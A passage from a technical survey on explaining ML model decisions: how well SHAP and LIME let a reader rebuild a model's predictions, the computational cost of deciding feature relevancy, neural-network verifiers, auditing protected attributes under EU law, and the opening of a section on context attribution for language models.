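Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model many times to answer it. Their experiments suggest that a fairly small number of queries can be enough. They found the correct answers for the first task by querying the model at 20 values of the feature, spread over 10% of its total range on either side of the instance. A user with query access could do the same without the scores.

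The theorem doesn't apply directly to relevancy, which concerns guarantees over the whole feature space rather than small changes near one point. As shown earlier, repeated queries can determine whether a categorical feature is necessary, but determining whether it is relevant may require querying about half of all inputs.

### Rebuilding the model from its explanations

In September 2026, Selbæk and Hammer proposed judging an explanation by how well it lets someone estimate what the model would predict for a new case.

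The researchers grouped the training cases into up to 20 ranges of each feature's values and averaged the feature's SHAP or LIME scores in each range, which gave one curve per feature. To predict a new case, they read one value from each curve and added the values. They compared the results with two methods that produce curves directly. Partial dependence shows the average prediction at each value of a feature when the other features keep their values from the data. Accumulated local effects add up the changes in the prediction as the feature changes in small steps.

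They used 13 real datasets and four kinds of model. For classification, they used the AUC to measure how well each predictor recovered the true outcomes. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Original models, on average | 0.917 |
| Additive spline model trained on the outcomes | 0.900 |
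| SHAP | 0.895 |
| Partial dependence | 0.890 |
| Linear model trained on the outcomes | 0.883 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.870 |
| LIME | 0.845 |

SHAP comes close to the original models in AUC, but so does an ordinary linear model, which does better than two of the four explanation methods. A high AUC here may therefore mainly mean that the datasets are easy to predict by adding up separate effects.

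The differences were larger when the target was the model's own output instead of the true outcome. SHAP reproduced 80% of the variation in the output, accumulated local effects 71%, partial dependence 70% and LIME 54%. LIME's figure was low partly because its fitting method shrinks the coefficients, and rescaling the curves raised it to 76%.

SHAP was slightly worse than partial dependence on five artificial datasets with independent features, but did better on the real datasets, where features depend on each other. This fits Selbæk and Hammer's proof that when features are independent, adding up partial dependence curves gives the best possible additive summary of a model.

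Good predictions still don't show that the scores identify relevant features. In the loan example, the four possible applicants have these exact SHAP scores:

| Guarantor | Debts | Decision | Score for guarantor | Score for debts | Rebuilt prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | approve | 3/8 | −1/8 | 3/4 |
| yes | no | approve | 1/8 | 1/8 | 5/4 |
| no | no | approve | −1/8 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
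| no | yes | reject | −3/8 | −3/8 | 1/4 |

The average score is 1/4 for having a guarantor, −1/4 for having no guarantor, −1/4 for having debts, and 1/4 for having no debts. Adding each applicant's two average scores to the overall average of 3/4 gives the rebuilt predictions in the last column. All three approved applicants have higher predictions than the rejected one, so the AUC is a perfect 1. Yet for the first applicant, the rebuilt predictor subtracts 1/4 for debts, which are irrelevant to that decision.

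A predictor can also be very accurate while leaving out nearly all the relevant features. In the earlier model with 21 features, a predictor that uses only feature 1 is wrong at just one input, yet it leaves out the other 20 features that are relevant when every feature equals 1.

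## When is a method built for one kind of model better?

A method designed for one kind of model can sometimes determine whether a feature is relevant much faster than the general-purpose algorithm, which may need hundreds of millions of sufficiency tests. It is faster because it uses facts about the model that those tests don't provide. SHAP scores and samples of predictions aren't substitutes for either method, because they don't determine relevancy.

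Weighted votes are a simple example. Suppose everyone votes yes and a proposal passes with M votes to spare. A member t is relevant if some group of other members could switch to "no" without defeating the proposal, but would defeat it if t switched too. The group must have at most M votes without t and more than M with t. The 1958 European vote had 5 votes to spare, so Luxembourg, with its single vote, would be relevant only if some group of other countries had exactly 5 votes, and none did.

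An algorithm can list all possible totals up to M by adding one member at a time, which takes about M steps per member. In the 31-feature majority vote with an extra feature that has no effect, M is 15, so this takes about 500 steps. An algorithm that relies on sufficiency tests has to run more than 300 million tests.

The same method works for any two-class linear model with small whole-number weights, if we count a feature's "votes" as the largest amount it can lower the score. If the weights have many digits, the number of possible totals can double with every added feature, and the method becomes impractical.

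### The cost for each model family

This table combines results from Huang, Cooper and colleagues and Capdevielle and Cifuentes with a few that follow from them. The results are for models in which every feature has a small number of possible values. An NP-complete problem is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP, and "Σ₂ᴾ-complete" means the same for the class Σ₂ᴾ.

| Model family | Sufficiency test | Necessity | Relevancy |
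|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | P | P | P |
| Linear models | P | P | NP-complete |
| Monotonic classifiers | P | P | NP-complete |
| Ordered binary decision diagrams | P | P | NP-complete |
| Free binary decision diagrams, d-DNNF circuits | P | P | NP-complete |
| DNF formulas | no fast method known | P | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Random forests, boosted trees, neural networks | no fast method known | P | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |

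Necessity is easy to test in every row because the test takes only one query per alternative value of the feature. Relevancy is in NP whenever the sufficiency test takes polynomial time, since two such tests are enough to check a proposed witness.

Huang, Cooper and colleagues showed that relevancy for forests, boosted trees and neural networks is no harder than Σ₂ᴾ. It is also at least that hard, because all three can represent any DNF formula. A DNF formula is a list of conditions, such as "x1 and x2, or x3 and x4", that gives class 1 when at least one condition holds. For a formula with n conditions, a forest can have one tree per condition, which votes for class 1 when the condition holds, and n − 1 trees that always vote for class 1. A single true condition then produces a majority. A neural network can do the same with one neuron per condition.

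### Decision trees

A decision tree's contrastive sets come from the paths that end in another class. The set for each path contains the features whose values in the instance v fail a test on that path. The algorithm ignores any path with contradictory tests, such as tests that require an income both below 30,000 and above 60,000.

Suppose a tree for the majority example tests feature 1, then feature 2, and then feature 3 if the first two disagree. Three paths end in class 0:

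| Path to class 0 | Failed at (1,1,1,1) | Failed at (1,1,0,1) |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0, x2 = 0 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x3 = 0 | 1, 3 | 1 |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 0 | 2, 3 | 2 |

At (1,1,1,1), no list contains another, so features 1, 2 and 3 are relevant. At (1,1,0,1), the algorithm discards {1,2} because it contains {1}. Features 1 and 2 are then relevant, and each is also necessary because one list contains only that feature.

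Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove that this also works for numerical features. For a tree with n features and N nodes, finding all the relevant features takes on the order of n·N² steps. They also give an algorithm that finds all the necessary features in about n + N steps.

These bounds depend on the size of the tree, which can be very large. A tree for the 31-feature majority vote needs more than 300 million paths to class 0, because each path supplies at most one minimal contrastive set. A binary decision diagram for the same vote needs only 256 test nodes, because branches with the same number of ones and zeros so far can merge.

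### Decision diagrams

In a free binary decision diagram, no path tests the same feature twice. In an ordered one, all paths also test the features in the same order. According to *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018), an ordered diagram makes many tasks easy, such as counting the inputs with class 1. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2024) shows that finding one minimal sufficient set for such a diagram also takes polynomial time.

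Huang, Cooper and colleagues proved that relevancy is NP-hard for free diagrams, but Capdevielle and Cifuentes listed ordered diagrams as an open case in July 2025. A short argument shows that relevancy is NP-hard for them too. Given any logical formula made of clauses, we can build an ordered diagram where a feature t is relevant exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Besides t, the diagram has one "switch" feature per clause and two features per variable, one for "true" and one for "false". In the instance, every feature is 0, or off. The diagram tests t first:

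- If t is on, the class is 1 when all the switches are on and each variable has exactly one of its two features on.
- If t is off, the diagram finds the first switch that is on. The class is 1 if all the features that make that switch's clause false are also on.

Otherwise, the class is 0. Both branches test the switches first and then the variables' features in the same order. The diagram's size grows only in proportion to the size of the formula.

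Suppose some assignment satisfies the formula. Turning on t, all the switches, and the features for this assignment changes the class to 1. If t stays off, no subset of the other changes is enough, because the assignment doesn't make any clause false. So t belongs to a minimal contrastive set and is relevant.

Now suppose that no assignment satisfies the formula. Any change that gives class 1 with t on includes a full assignment, which must make some clause false. Turning on that clause's switch and the features that make the clause false changes the class without t, so t is irrelevant. Any algorithm that decides relevancy for ordered diagrams can therefore decide satisfiability.

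### One formula for a circuit

A d-DNNF circuit combines feature values with AND and OR. The parts joined by an AND never share a feature, and no two parts joined by an OR are true for the same input. Both kinds of decision diagram can be rewritten as d-DNNF circuits.

The earlier example with a necessary feature has this circuit:

(x1 AND (x2 OR (NOT x2 AND x4))) OR (NOT x1 AND x3 AND x4)

The instance is (0,1,0,0), with class 0. To test whether a set of features is sufficient, we mark an input of the circuit as true if it is true for the instance or its feature is free. We then work upwards through the ANDs and ORs. If the final output is false, no values of the free features can give class 1, so the set is sufficient. The test works because the parts of an AND have no features in common and so can't need conflicting values.

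Huang, Cooper and colleagues use this calculation to turn the whole relevancy question into one SAT formula. The formula has a true/false variable for each feature, which shows whether the feature is in the set, and two copies of the circuit:

- In the first copy, the features in the set are fixed, and the output must be false. The set is then sufficient.
- In the second copy, the target feature t is free even though it is in the set, and the output must be true. The set is then not sufficient without t.

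Any solution is a witness for t, and if there is no solution, t is irrelevant. For feature 3, the solver can return {1,3} or {1,2,3}. (The preprint also gives {1,4} as an answer, but the formula requires the set to contain feature 3.) Feature 2 has no solution because the first copy requires feature 1 and at least one of features 3 and 4 to be fixed, and the output is then false in the second copy as well.

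This shortcut doesn't work for a forest because there is no equally simple way to calculate sufficiency, so the general-purpose algorithm uses a solver to test each set separately.

Huang, Cooper and colleagues tested the formula on sentential decision diagrams, a type of d-DNNF circuit, learned from 11 datasets. They asked 100 questions per circuit, each about a random instance and a feature that occurs in the circuit. These are five of the results:

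| Dataset | Features | Nodes | Answered yes | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLTCS | 183 | 6,661 | 100% | 0.5 s | 1.4 s |
| Plants | 244 | 6,724 | 97% | 20.6 s | 950.7 s |
| Jester | 254 | 7,857 | 85% | 22.7 s | 362.1 s |
| RCV-1 | 410 | 9,472 | 90% | 11.2 s | 153.6 s |
| DNA | 513 | 8,570 | 91% | 11.0 s | 86.3 s |

The largest circuit has more than ten times as many features as any forest in the earlier experiments. The average time was under 25 seconds for every dataset, but one question took almost 16 minutes.

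The experiments used only instances of class 0. For class 1, the method needs a circuit for the opposite prediction. That circuit is easy to compute for sentential decision diagrams, but it may have a different size, so the running times could differ. The models in the experiments were also already circuits. Someone with a different kind of model would first have to convert it to a circuit, which might be too large to use.

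### Testing sufficiency in a neural network

A neural-network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's output has some property for every input in a region. It can test the chosen features for sufficiency if the region contains every input that matches the instance on those features.

Many verifiers calculate a range for each neuron's output and pass these ranges through the network. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with three features and the instance (0,1,1). If features 2 and 3 are fixed and feature 1 can vary from 0 to 1, the score for the predicted class is between 46 and 55, and the score for the other class is between 15 and 22. The predicted class always has the higher score, so features 2 and 3 are sufficient.

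If the ranges overlap, the set may still be sufficient, because the calculated ranges can be wider than the real ones. The verifier can then split the problem into cases, for instance one where a particular neuron is active and one where it isn't. The number of cases can grow exponentially, so verifiers usually have a time limit and sometimes return "unknown".

Researchers also usually limit how far each free feature can move from its value in the instance, so "sufficient" becomes a weaker claim that applies only near that instance. Allowing larger changes can make an irrelevant feature relevant or a relevant one irrelevant, as can adding rows to a sample.

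The standard method for finding a minimal sufficient set tries removing each feature in turn and calls the verifier each time. Bassan and colleagues make this faster by merging neurons that behave similarly. The smaller network returns ranges that always include the original network's output, so any set that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If a set fails the test on the smaller network, the algorithm checks the counterexample on the original. If the original predicts the same class for the counterexample as before, the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and tries again.

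They tested this on networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The explanation sizes are averages at a time limit of 100 seconds for MNIST, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for GTSRB:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels per image | 784 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Largest change per pixel | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Time to finish, standard method | 208 s | 1,838 s | 23,504 s |
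| Time to finish, merged neurons | 122 s | 1,181 s | 10,235 s |
| Pixels at time limit, standard method | 409 | 449 | 502 |
| Pixels at time limit, merged neurons | 204 | 308 | 231 |

Merging neurons saves a lot of time, but explaining a traffic sign image still takes nearly three hours. The explanations are also large given how little the pixels can change.

FaVeX, an algorithm introduced in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026), speeds up the standard method in other ways. It tests groups of pixels together, reuses case splits from earlier tests, and starts each search for a counterexample from the input that has come closest to being one so far. On small networks, it was up to about 34 times as fast as testing pixels one by one with the same verifier.

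For large networks, they also changed how the algorithm treats an "unknown" result. The usual approach keeps such a pixel fixed. De Palma and colleagues label it "unknown" but let it vary in later tests, which makes counterexamples easier to find. These are their results for MNIST, where "activations" are the neurons that make a network non-linear:

| Activations | Largest change per pixel | Pixels in explanation | Labelled unknown | Average time |
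|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 71 | not applicable | 21 s |
| 100 | 0.2 | 83 | not applicable | 48 s |
| about 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 94 | 10 min |
| about 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 249 | 74 min |

The last row is an average over only three images. With the usual approach, the same network took about four hours per image, and the algorithm found no counterexamples. De Palma and colleagues note that even their largest networks, with millions of parameters, are small compared with those in many real applications.

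### Does a verified explanation decide relevancy?

Both methods look for one explanation, so they don't decide relevancy for every feature. If the verifier settles every test, the features in the explanation are relevant within the permitted changes, but those left out could be relevant too. A user interested in one feature can have the algorithm try to remove it last, which makes it more likely to stay in the explanation. If the algorithm still removes it, the feature could be relevant or irrelevant.

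If the algorithm runs out of time, even the features in the explanation may be irrelevant. Similarly, once some pixels are labelled unknown, De Palma and colleagues' counterexamples may not show that the pixel being tested is relevant. Suppose the verifier finds a counterexample after freeing pixel 50, with several unknown pixels already free. Those other pixels might have changed the class without pixel 50. The counterexample proves that at least one of the changed pixels is relevant, but not which one.

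A verifier could also run the sufficiency tests for the general-purpose algorithm, but this could be very slow. For one of the random forests, the algorithm took about 11,000 rounds on average to show that a feature was irrelevant. At one second per round, that would take more than three hours, and a single test on a large network can take much longer. If the verifier returned "unknown" for a set, the algorithm could skip that set, but it could then no longer answer "no" with certainty.

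Checking whether a feature is necessary is much easier. It takes one verifier call in which only that feature can vary. Unlike querying the model, this call can prove that a continuous feature is not necessary.

### Networks that add up separate effects

Some networks have a structure that makes explanations easier to compute. A neural additive model, for example, has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs, so a verifier can calculate how far each feature could lower the score for the predicted class. To find a smallest sufficient set, an algorithm frees features, starting with those that could lower the score least, and stops before the total drop could change the class.

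Deciding relevancy is harder, even for these models. The possible losses act like votes in a weighted vote, so the algorithm has to check whether some group of other features has a total loss just below the limit. Sorting the losses gives one smallest explanation but doesn't show whether such a group exists.

Additive models also can't represent interactions between features. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies models that add small networks for groups of features, and proves that finding a smallest sufficient set for these models is Σ₂ᴾ-hard, even if group size has a fixed limit.

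They propose two ways around this. One is a stricter test in which a free feature can take a different value in each small network. Suppose feature 2 is free and affects two small networks. If it is 0, their outputs are −2 and 3, and if it is 1, they are 3 and −2. The total is always 1, so the class can't change. But the stricter test allows a total of −4, because feature 2 can be 0 in the first network and 1 in the second. A set that passes this test is always sufficient, but it may contain features that the ordinary test would remove, so passing doesn't prove that its features are relevant.

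The other way is to train a model whose features form small, separate groups that don't interact. The algorithm can then treat each group as a single unit and find a smallest set under the ordinary definition.

Refaeli and colleagues tested the second approach on nine tabular datasets, with changes of at most 0.1 per feature. Depending on the dataset, explanations contained an average of 2% to 31% of the features and took an average of 40 seconds to 14 minutes to find. On a German credit dataset, the smallest sets had 31% of the features and took under four minutes to find, while removing features one at a time left 66% and took 51 minutes. On the California housing dataset, however, removing features one at a time was five times as fast and gave only slightly larger explanations.

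### Checking heuristic explanations

Exact methods can also test explanations from faster tools. In 2019, Ignatiev et al. and Narodytska et al. did this for LIME, SHAP and Anchors. More recently, Bassan et al. used 100 images to check explanations from Anchors and SIS, another tool that looks for small sufficient sets by sampling.

On each of the three datasets, at most a quarter of Anchors' explanations were sufficient, and the same was true of SIS. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but only 3% of its explanations were sufficient on CIFAR-10 and 17% on GTSRB. For SIS, the figures were 0% and 6%.

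An explanation fails this check if it has even one exception, and Anchors allows a few, so some failures are expected. But the verifier considered only tiny changes to the pixels, and many more explanations might fail if the free pixels could take any value. These results are strong evidence against treating an anchor as a guarantee, but they don't show how often an anchor would mislead someone in practice.

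### Comparing the methods

This table compares the main exact methods with three that need less access:

| Method | Access | What it establishes | Typical cost | Model size tested or main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path lists | full decision tree | relevancy of every feature | polynomial in the tree's size | trees can be very large |
| Two-copy formula | full d-DNNF circuit | relevancy of one feature | seconds, sometimes minutes | about 500 features |
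| General-purpose algorithm | logical description of the model | relevancy of one feature | up to about a minute on average | forests with 100 trees and 40 features |
| General-purpose algorithm, monotonic version | queries, if the model is known to be monotonic | relevancy of one feature | seconds | small networks |
| Neural-network verifier | full network | one sufficient set for limited changes | seconds to hours | about 230,000 activations |
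| Sample-based algorithm | table of predictions | relevancy in the sample | seconds to hours | up to 250 features |
| Anchors | queries | a rule that is probably precise | about a second | any model that is quick to query |
| SHAP | queries | average effects, not relevancy | often thousands of queries | any model that is quick to query |

The exact methods require someone to write and maintain an encoding for each model family. A bank that replaces a random forest with a neural network would need a different sufficiency test, and the new one might be too slow. A dedicated method is most clearly better for decision trees, because the algorithm for them is simple, exact and finds all the relevant features at once. For a random forest, the general-purpose algorithm is a reasonable choice despite its worst case.

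An exact answer can also be hard to use. De Palma and colleagues' explanations for the largest MNIST network contained more than half of the pixels on average. A user may learn more from a shorter rule with a few exceptions, as long as they know it has exceptions.

Finally, exact methods usually need the full model, which its owner may refuse to share. The owner could instead run the method and publish only the evidence. If a feature is relevant, this evidence can be a minimal contrastive set that contains the feature. As shown earlier, an outsider can check such a set with a few queries if it is small. A claim that a feature is irrelevant generally has no such short check, so the outsider has to trust the owner or ask to see the model.

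## Can relevancy show that a protected attribute influenced a decision?

One proposed use of relevancy is to detect discrimination. Huang, Izza and Marques-Silva write that if a sensitive feature such as ethnic origin occurs in some explanation of a prediction, this "would represent a violation" of existing rules and guidelines. An auditor could then run the general-purpose algorithm once for each sensitive feature, report any that are relevant, and clear the model of using the others.

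This plan relies on five assumptions:

- A relevant attribute influenced the decision.
- The inputs that make the attribute relevant can occur.
- An irrelevant attribute had no influence.
- The auditor is testing the model that makes the decisions.
- A decision that depends on the attribute is unlawful.

Each of them can fail.

### Relevant attributes in unbiased decisions

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, call a decision biased if changing only protected features can change it. In one of their examples, a college admits applicants with good grades if they also passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Gender and hometown are the protected features.

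Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. Her minimal sufficient sets are {grades, exam} and {grades, hometown}, so her hometown is relevant. But the decision is not biased, because the college would admit her regardless of her gender or hometown.

Bob has good grades and comes from a rich town, but he did not pass the exam. The minimal sufficient sets for his admission are grades with gender, and grades with hometown. Neither protected feature is necessary, since each can substitute for the other. But the college would reject a woman from a poorer town with the same grades and exam result, so this decision is biased.

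Testing hometown alone can't distinguish these two cases, because hometown is relevant to both decisions and necessary to neither. Testing gender can, because it is relevant only to Bob's decision, but testing each feature separately isn't always enough. For a man with Lisa's grades, exam result and hometown, both protected features are relevant and neither is necessary, as with Bob, but the decision is unbiased because he passed the exam. Darwiche and Hirth prove that a decision is biased exactly when every minimal sufficient set contains at least one protected feature, though not necessarily the same one. In other words, the protected features together are a contrastive set. An auditor with query access can check this by trying every other combination of their values. For two genders, five age bands and ten regions, that takes 99 queries, however complicated the model is.

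Darwiche and Hirth prove that if a protected feature is relevant to any decision, the model makes a biased decision on some input. Here, the college's model would admit Heather, a woman with good grades and a rich hometown who did not pass the exam, but reject Nancy, who differs from her only in hometown. Lisa's explanation is therefore evidence against the model, provided that applicants like Heather and Nancy can exist.

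### Inputs that cannot occur

The ordinary definition of sufficiency covers every combination of feature values, including impossible ones. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2021) treats the classifier as undefined on inputs that break a known constraint. A set of features is then sufficient if every possible input that has the instance's values for those features gets class c.

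Suppose an insurer's model has two binary features, whether the applicant is a woman and whether the applicant is pregnant, and a constraint rules out pregnant men. The table shows how the constraint changes the minimal sufficient sets for three different models:

| Who pays the higher premium | Applicant | Sets for all four inputs | Sets for the three possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| pregnant women | pregnant woman | {woman, pregnant} | {pregnant} |
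| anyone who is pregnant | man, not pregnant | {not pregnant} | {not pregnant}, {man} |
| all women | pregnant woman | {woman} | {woman}, {pregnant} |

In the first row, gender is relevant only because a pregnant man would pay less. The constraint excludes that case, so gender becomes irrelevant. The models in the first two rows treat all possible applicants identically. Gorji and Rubin argue that such models should have the same explanations, and their definition ensures that they do.

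In the second row, the constraint has the opposite effect. The model doesn't use gender, but knowing that the applicant is a man is enough to know that he isn't pregnant, so {man} also explains the decision and gender becomes relevant. Cooper and Amgoud call an explanation like this superfluous, and remove it if another one covers all the same possible inputs and at least one more. Here, {not pregnant} covers men as well as women who aren't pregnant, while {man} covers only men, so they remove {man} and gender is irrelevant again. The same rule removes {pregnant} in the third row.

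This rule can cause problems in an audit. If two features always go together, explanations based on either one cover the same inputs, and Cooper and Amgoud's most selective definition keeps only one of them. Gorji and Rubin also suggest picking one arbitrarily. If one of the features is ethnic group, that choice could determine whether the auditor sees it. Reporting all the equivalent explanations would be safer.

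Constraints can also hide bias. In the third row, changing only the pregnant woman's gender produces an impossible input. If the auditor tries only possible inputs, Darwiche and Hirth's test finds no bias in her decision, although the model charges every woman more.

The constraint may also be wrong, because some transgender men become pregnant and their records may list them as male. A model could treat these applicants badly, and an auditor who had ruled them out would never notice. Gorji and Rubin assume that constraints have no exceptions, so a pattern that holds for nearly everyone in the data does not qualify as a constraint.

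Gorji and Rubin's definition adds little computation to a solver-based method. They prove that assigning class c to all impossible inputs gives the same explanations, so the general-purpose algorithm can reuse an ordinary sufficiency test and works as before. But faster methods for particular model families may fail. For a monotonic classifier, the lowest point that the algorithm needs to query may be impossible. In a decision tree, changing one feature may force a change in another, so a single path can produce several minimal contrastive sets.

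Cooper and Amgoud's coverage rule is more expensive. These are the costs for m features and, where there is a sample, n rows:

| Type of explanation | Checking one | Finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient set | up to m + 1 SAT calls | about m SAT calls |
| Minimal set with the widest coverage | Π₂ᴾ-complete | m coverage checks and 2m SAT calls |
| Minimal set with the widest coverage in a sample | polynomial | O(m²n²) steps |

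Problems in the class Π₂ᴾ have the form "for every choice, there is an input such that some condition holds", which swaps the "for every" and "there is" of Σ₂ᴾ. The table gives the computation needed for a single explanation, but to decide whether a protected feature belongs to any explanation, an algorithm may have to search many candidates.

### Postcodes and other proxies

A model can disadvantage a group without using group membership as an input. Suppose a bank's model uses only income and district, and rejects low-income applicants from the north. Ethnic groups A and B each have 500 applicants. In group A, 90% live in the north, compared with 10% in group B. In each group and district, half of the applicants have low incomes. The model rejects 225 applicants from group A, or 45%, and 25 from group B, or 5%.

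Ethnic group isn't an input to the model, so its relevancy can't be tested. If the bank added ethnic group as a third input and the model didn't use it, ethnic group would be irrelevant to every decision, even though applicants from group A are nine times as likely to be rejected.

Adding constraints would help only if the proxy were nearly perfect. If everyone in group A lived in the north and everyone in group B lived in the south, then belonging to group A and having a low income would guarantee rejection, so ethnic group would be relevant under Gorji and Rubin's definition. But in this example, people from both groups live in both districts at both income levels, so there is no constraint to add.

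The auditor could test the proxy instead. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) mentions home zip code as a feature an auditor might suspect of standing in for race, and Darwiche and Hirth include zip code in their examples of protected features. In the bank's model, district is necessary to every rejection, so this test would find it. But the auditor has to know which feature to suspect, and a model might infer ethnic group from several features that each look harmless. A relevant zip code is also not always a sign of discrimination, since a home insurer might use it to estimate flood risk.

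Relevancy only describes how a model's output depends on its inputs. A causal question is whether an applicant would have received a different decision if they had belonged to another ethnic group. In that case, they might also have grown up in another district and had a different income. Answering the question requires assumptions about how ethnicity affects those features, and querying the model can't provide them.

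Relevancy does not settle whether a decision is lawful. Many legal systems distinguish direct discrimination, where someone is treated worse because of a protected attribute, from indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule disadvantages a group without sufficient justification. The bank's use of district might be indirect discrimination, but a court would want to see the two rejection rates and hear the bank's reasons for using district, and a relevancy test provides neither. Age, by contrast, is relevant when a bank refuses to lend to children, but such refusals are usually lawful.

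Comparing rejection rates requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to, and banks may be reluctant to collect this information. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the AI Omnibus, a 2026 set of amendments to the EU's AI Act, allows providers and deployers of any AI system to process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct certain kinds of bias. The amendments don't require them to look for bias.

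### When the owner wants to hide something

LIME and SHAP test a model on altered inputs, many of which look unlike any real case. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest owner could exploit this to hide discrimination. Their models based decisions on race or gender alone when inputs looked realistic, but used harmless features when inputs looked artificial.

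They tested the models on data about criminal defendants, US communities and German loan applicants. They report that LIME and SHAP did not flag the sensitive attribute as important for any test case. Researchers have since proposed defences, including *SHLIME* (2025). Drawing more realistic replacement values, as some sampling methods do, should also make it harder for a model to distinguish test inputs from real ones.

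Changing only the protected feature is a simpler check and is harder to evade. If a model decides real cases by gender alone, changing an applicant's gender changes the decision, as long as the altered application still looks real. An exact relevancy test would also find gender, but it might flag many harmless features that the model uses to recognise artificial inputs. A perfect description of the realistic inputs would solve this problem, because the model's behaviour on other inputs would no longer count. In practice, however, there is rarely a sharp line between realistic and unrealistic inputs.

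Yadav and colleagues study audits in which the owner keeps the model secret but returns a class and an explanation for each query. The auditor wants to know whether a feature is useful, meaning that changing it alone can change the class. The simplest method ignores the explanations and queries random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If at least 1% of all such pairs get different classes, 299 pairs give a 95% chance of finding one.

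Honest explanations can reduce the number of queries, depending on the model and the type of explanation:

- **Linear models with counterfactuals.** The owner returns the closest input with a different class. The change from the original input is proportional to the model's weights, so a feature stays the same only if its weight is zero. One query is enough.
- **Linear models with anchors.** In the worst case, the anchors don't help. In an experiment on income data, typical anchors more than halved the number of queries needed to estimate the model's weights.
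- **Decision trees with paths.** The owner returns the path that the input followed. For a credit-default tree with 1,030 nodes, the auditor needed 54 queries on average, compared with 905 for random testing.

The algorithm for trees reports a feature as soon as it occurs on a path. This can be a mistake, because a tree may contain a redundant test whose branches all lead to the same class, so the auditor should look for a pair of inputs that confirms the result.

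If the owner answers every query using a different model, the auditor cannot detect this from the answers. Yadav and colleagues suggest giving the real model to a trusted third party to answer the queries. If the owner returns correct classes but false explanations, the auditor can check the explanations, but this may take more queries than the explanations save. Estimating an anchor's precision to within one percentage point takes thousands of queries, far more than the test without explanations needs. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend the test without explanations when the owner is likely to lie.

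They also suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. An owner could use one to prove that an answer came from a particular secret model. The auditor would still need evidence that the same model makes the decisions about real customers.

### What EU law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this right in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025).

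A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought that she should receive the personal data used, such as her date of birth, address and sex, and the mathematical formula and the value assigned to her for each factor. The expert also wanted the company to give her a sample of the model's predictions, in the form of a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

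The CJEU took a different approach. It held that people are entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a central passage quoted by the data-protection site datenschutz notizen. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025* describes this as explaining instead of disclosing the algorithm. The explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to a CJEU press release. Under the judgment, a national court could also find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to asking for a contrastive set, but it doesn't require the set to be minimal or the company to find all such sets.

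The GDPR also restricts automated decisions "based on" special categories of data, which include ethnic origin but not age or gender. There are exceptions, such as for explicit consent with suitable safeguards. The provision doesn't define "based on", which could mean that a feature is relevant to the decision, that it is necessary, or something else. A relevancy result might be useful evidence, but it wouldn't settle the legal question.

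Article 86 of the AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation for people significantly affected by decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Article 86 does not define "main elements" as relevant features or mention sufficient sets.

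Article 86 appears to apply already, because the AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026 and the AI Omnibus did not postpone the section that contains Article 86. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's timeline, the rules for classifying systems such as credit scoring as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, so a rejected loan applicant may have difficulty using Article 86 before then.

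Neither the CJEU's judgment nor Article 86 requires a relevancy test. A lender could probably meet much of what they require by explaining how it used the applicant's data and which changes would have led to approval, without checking whether a protected attribute was relevant.

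## Can these methods find which parts of a prompt mattered to a language model?

A language model takes a prompt, which can be any text, and writes a response. The prompt often includes context for the model to use, such as news articles or search results. A reader may want to know which parts of the context the response depended on, for instance because one part contains a mistake. Researchers call this problem context attribution.

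We can apply the earlier methods by dividing the context into words, sentences or documents and treating each one as a binary feature, which is 1 if it is in the prompt and 0 if we delete it. The instance is the original prompt, where every feature is 1. The feature space contains the original prompt and every version with some parts deleted, but no prompts with new or reworded text.

The output needs a definition too, because responses can be long, and a model that picks its words partly at random may answer the same prompt differently each time. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, compute the probability that the model would write its original response again, word for word, after each deletion. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also scores a single response. When the model chose words at random, this was the most frequent response in 500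 runs of the prompt.

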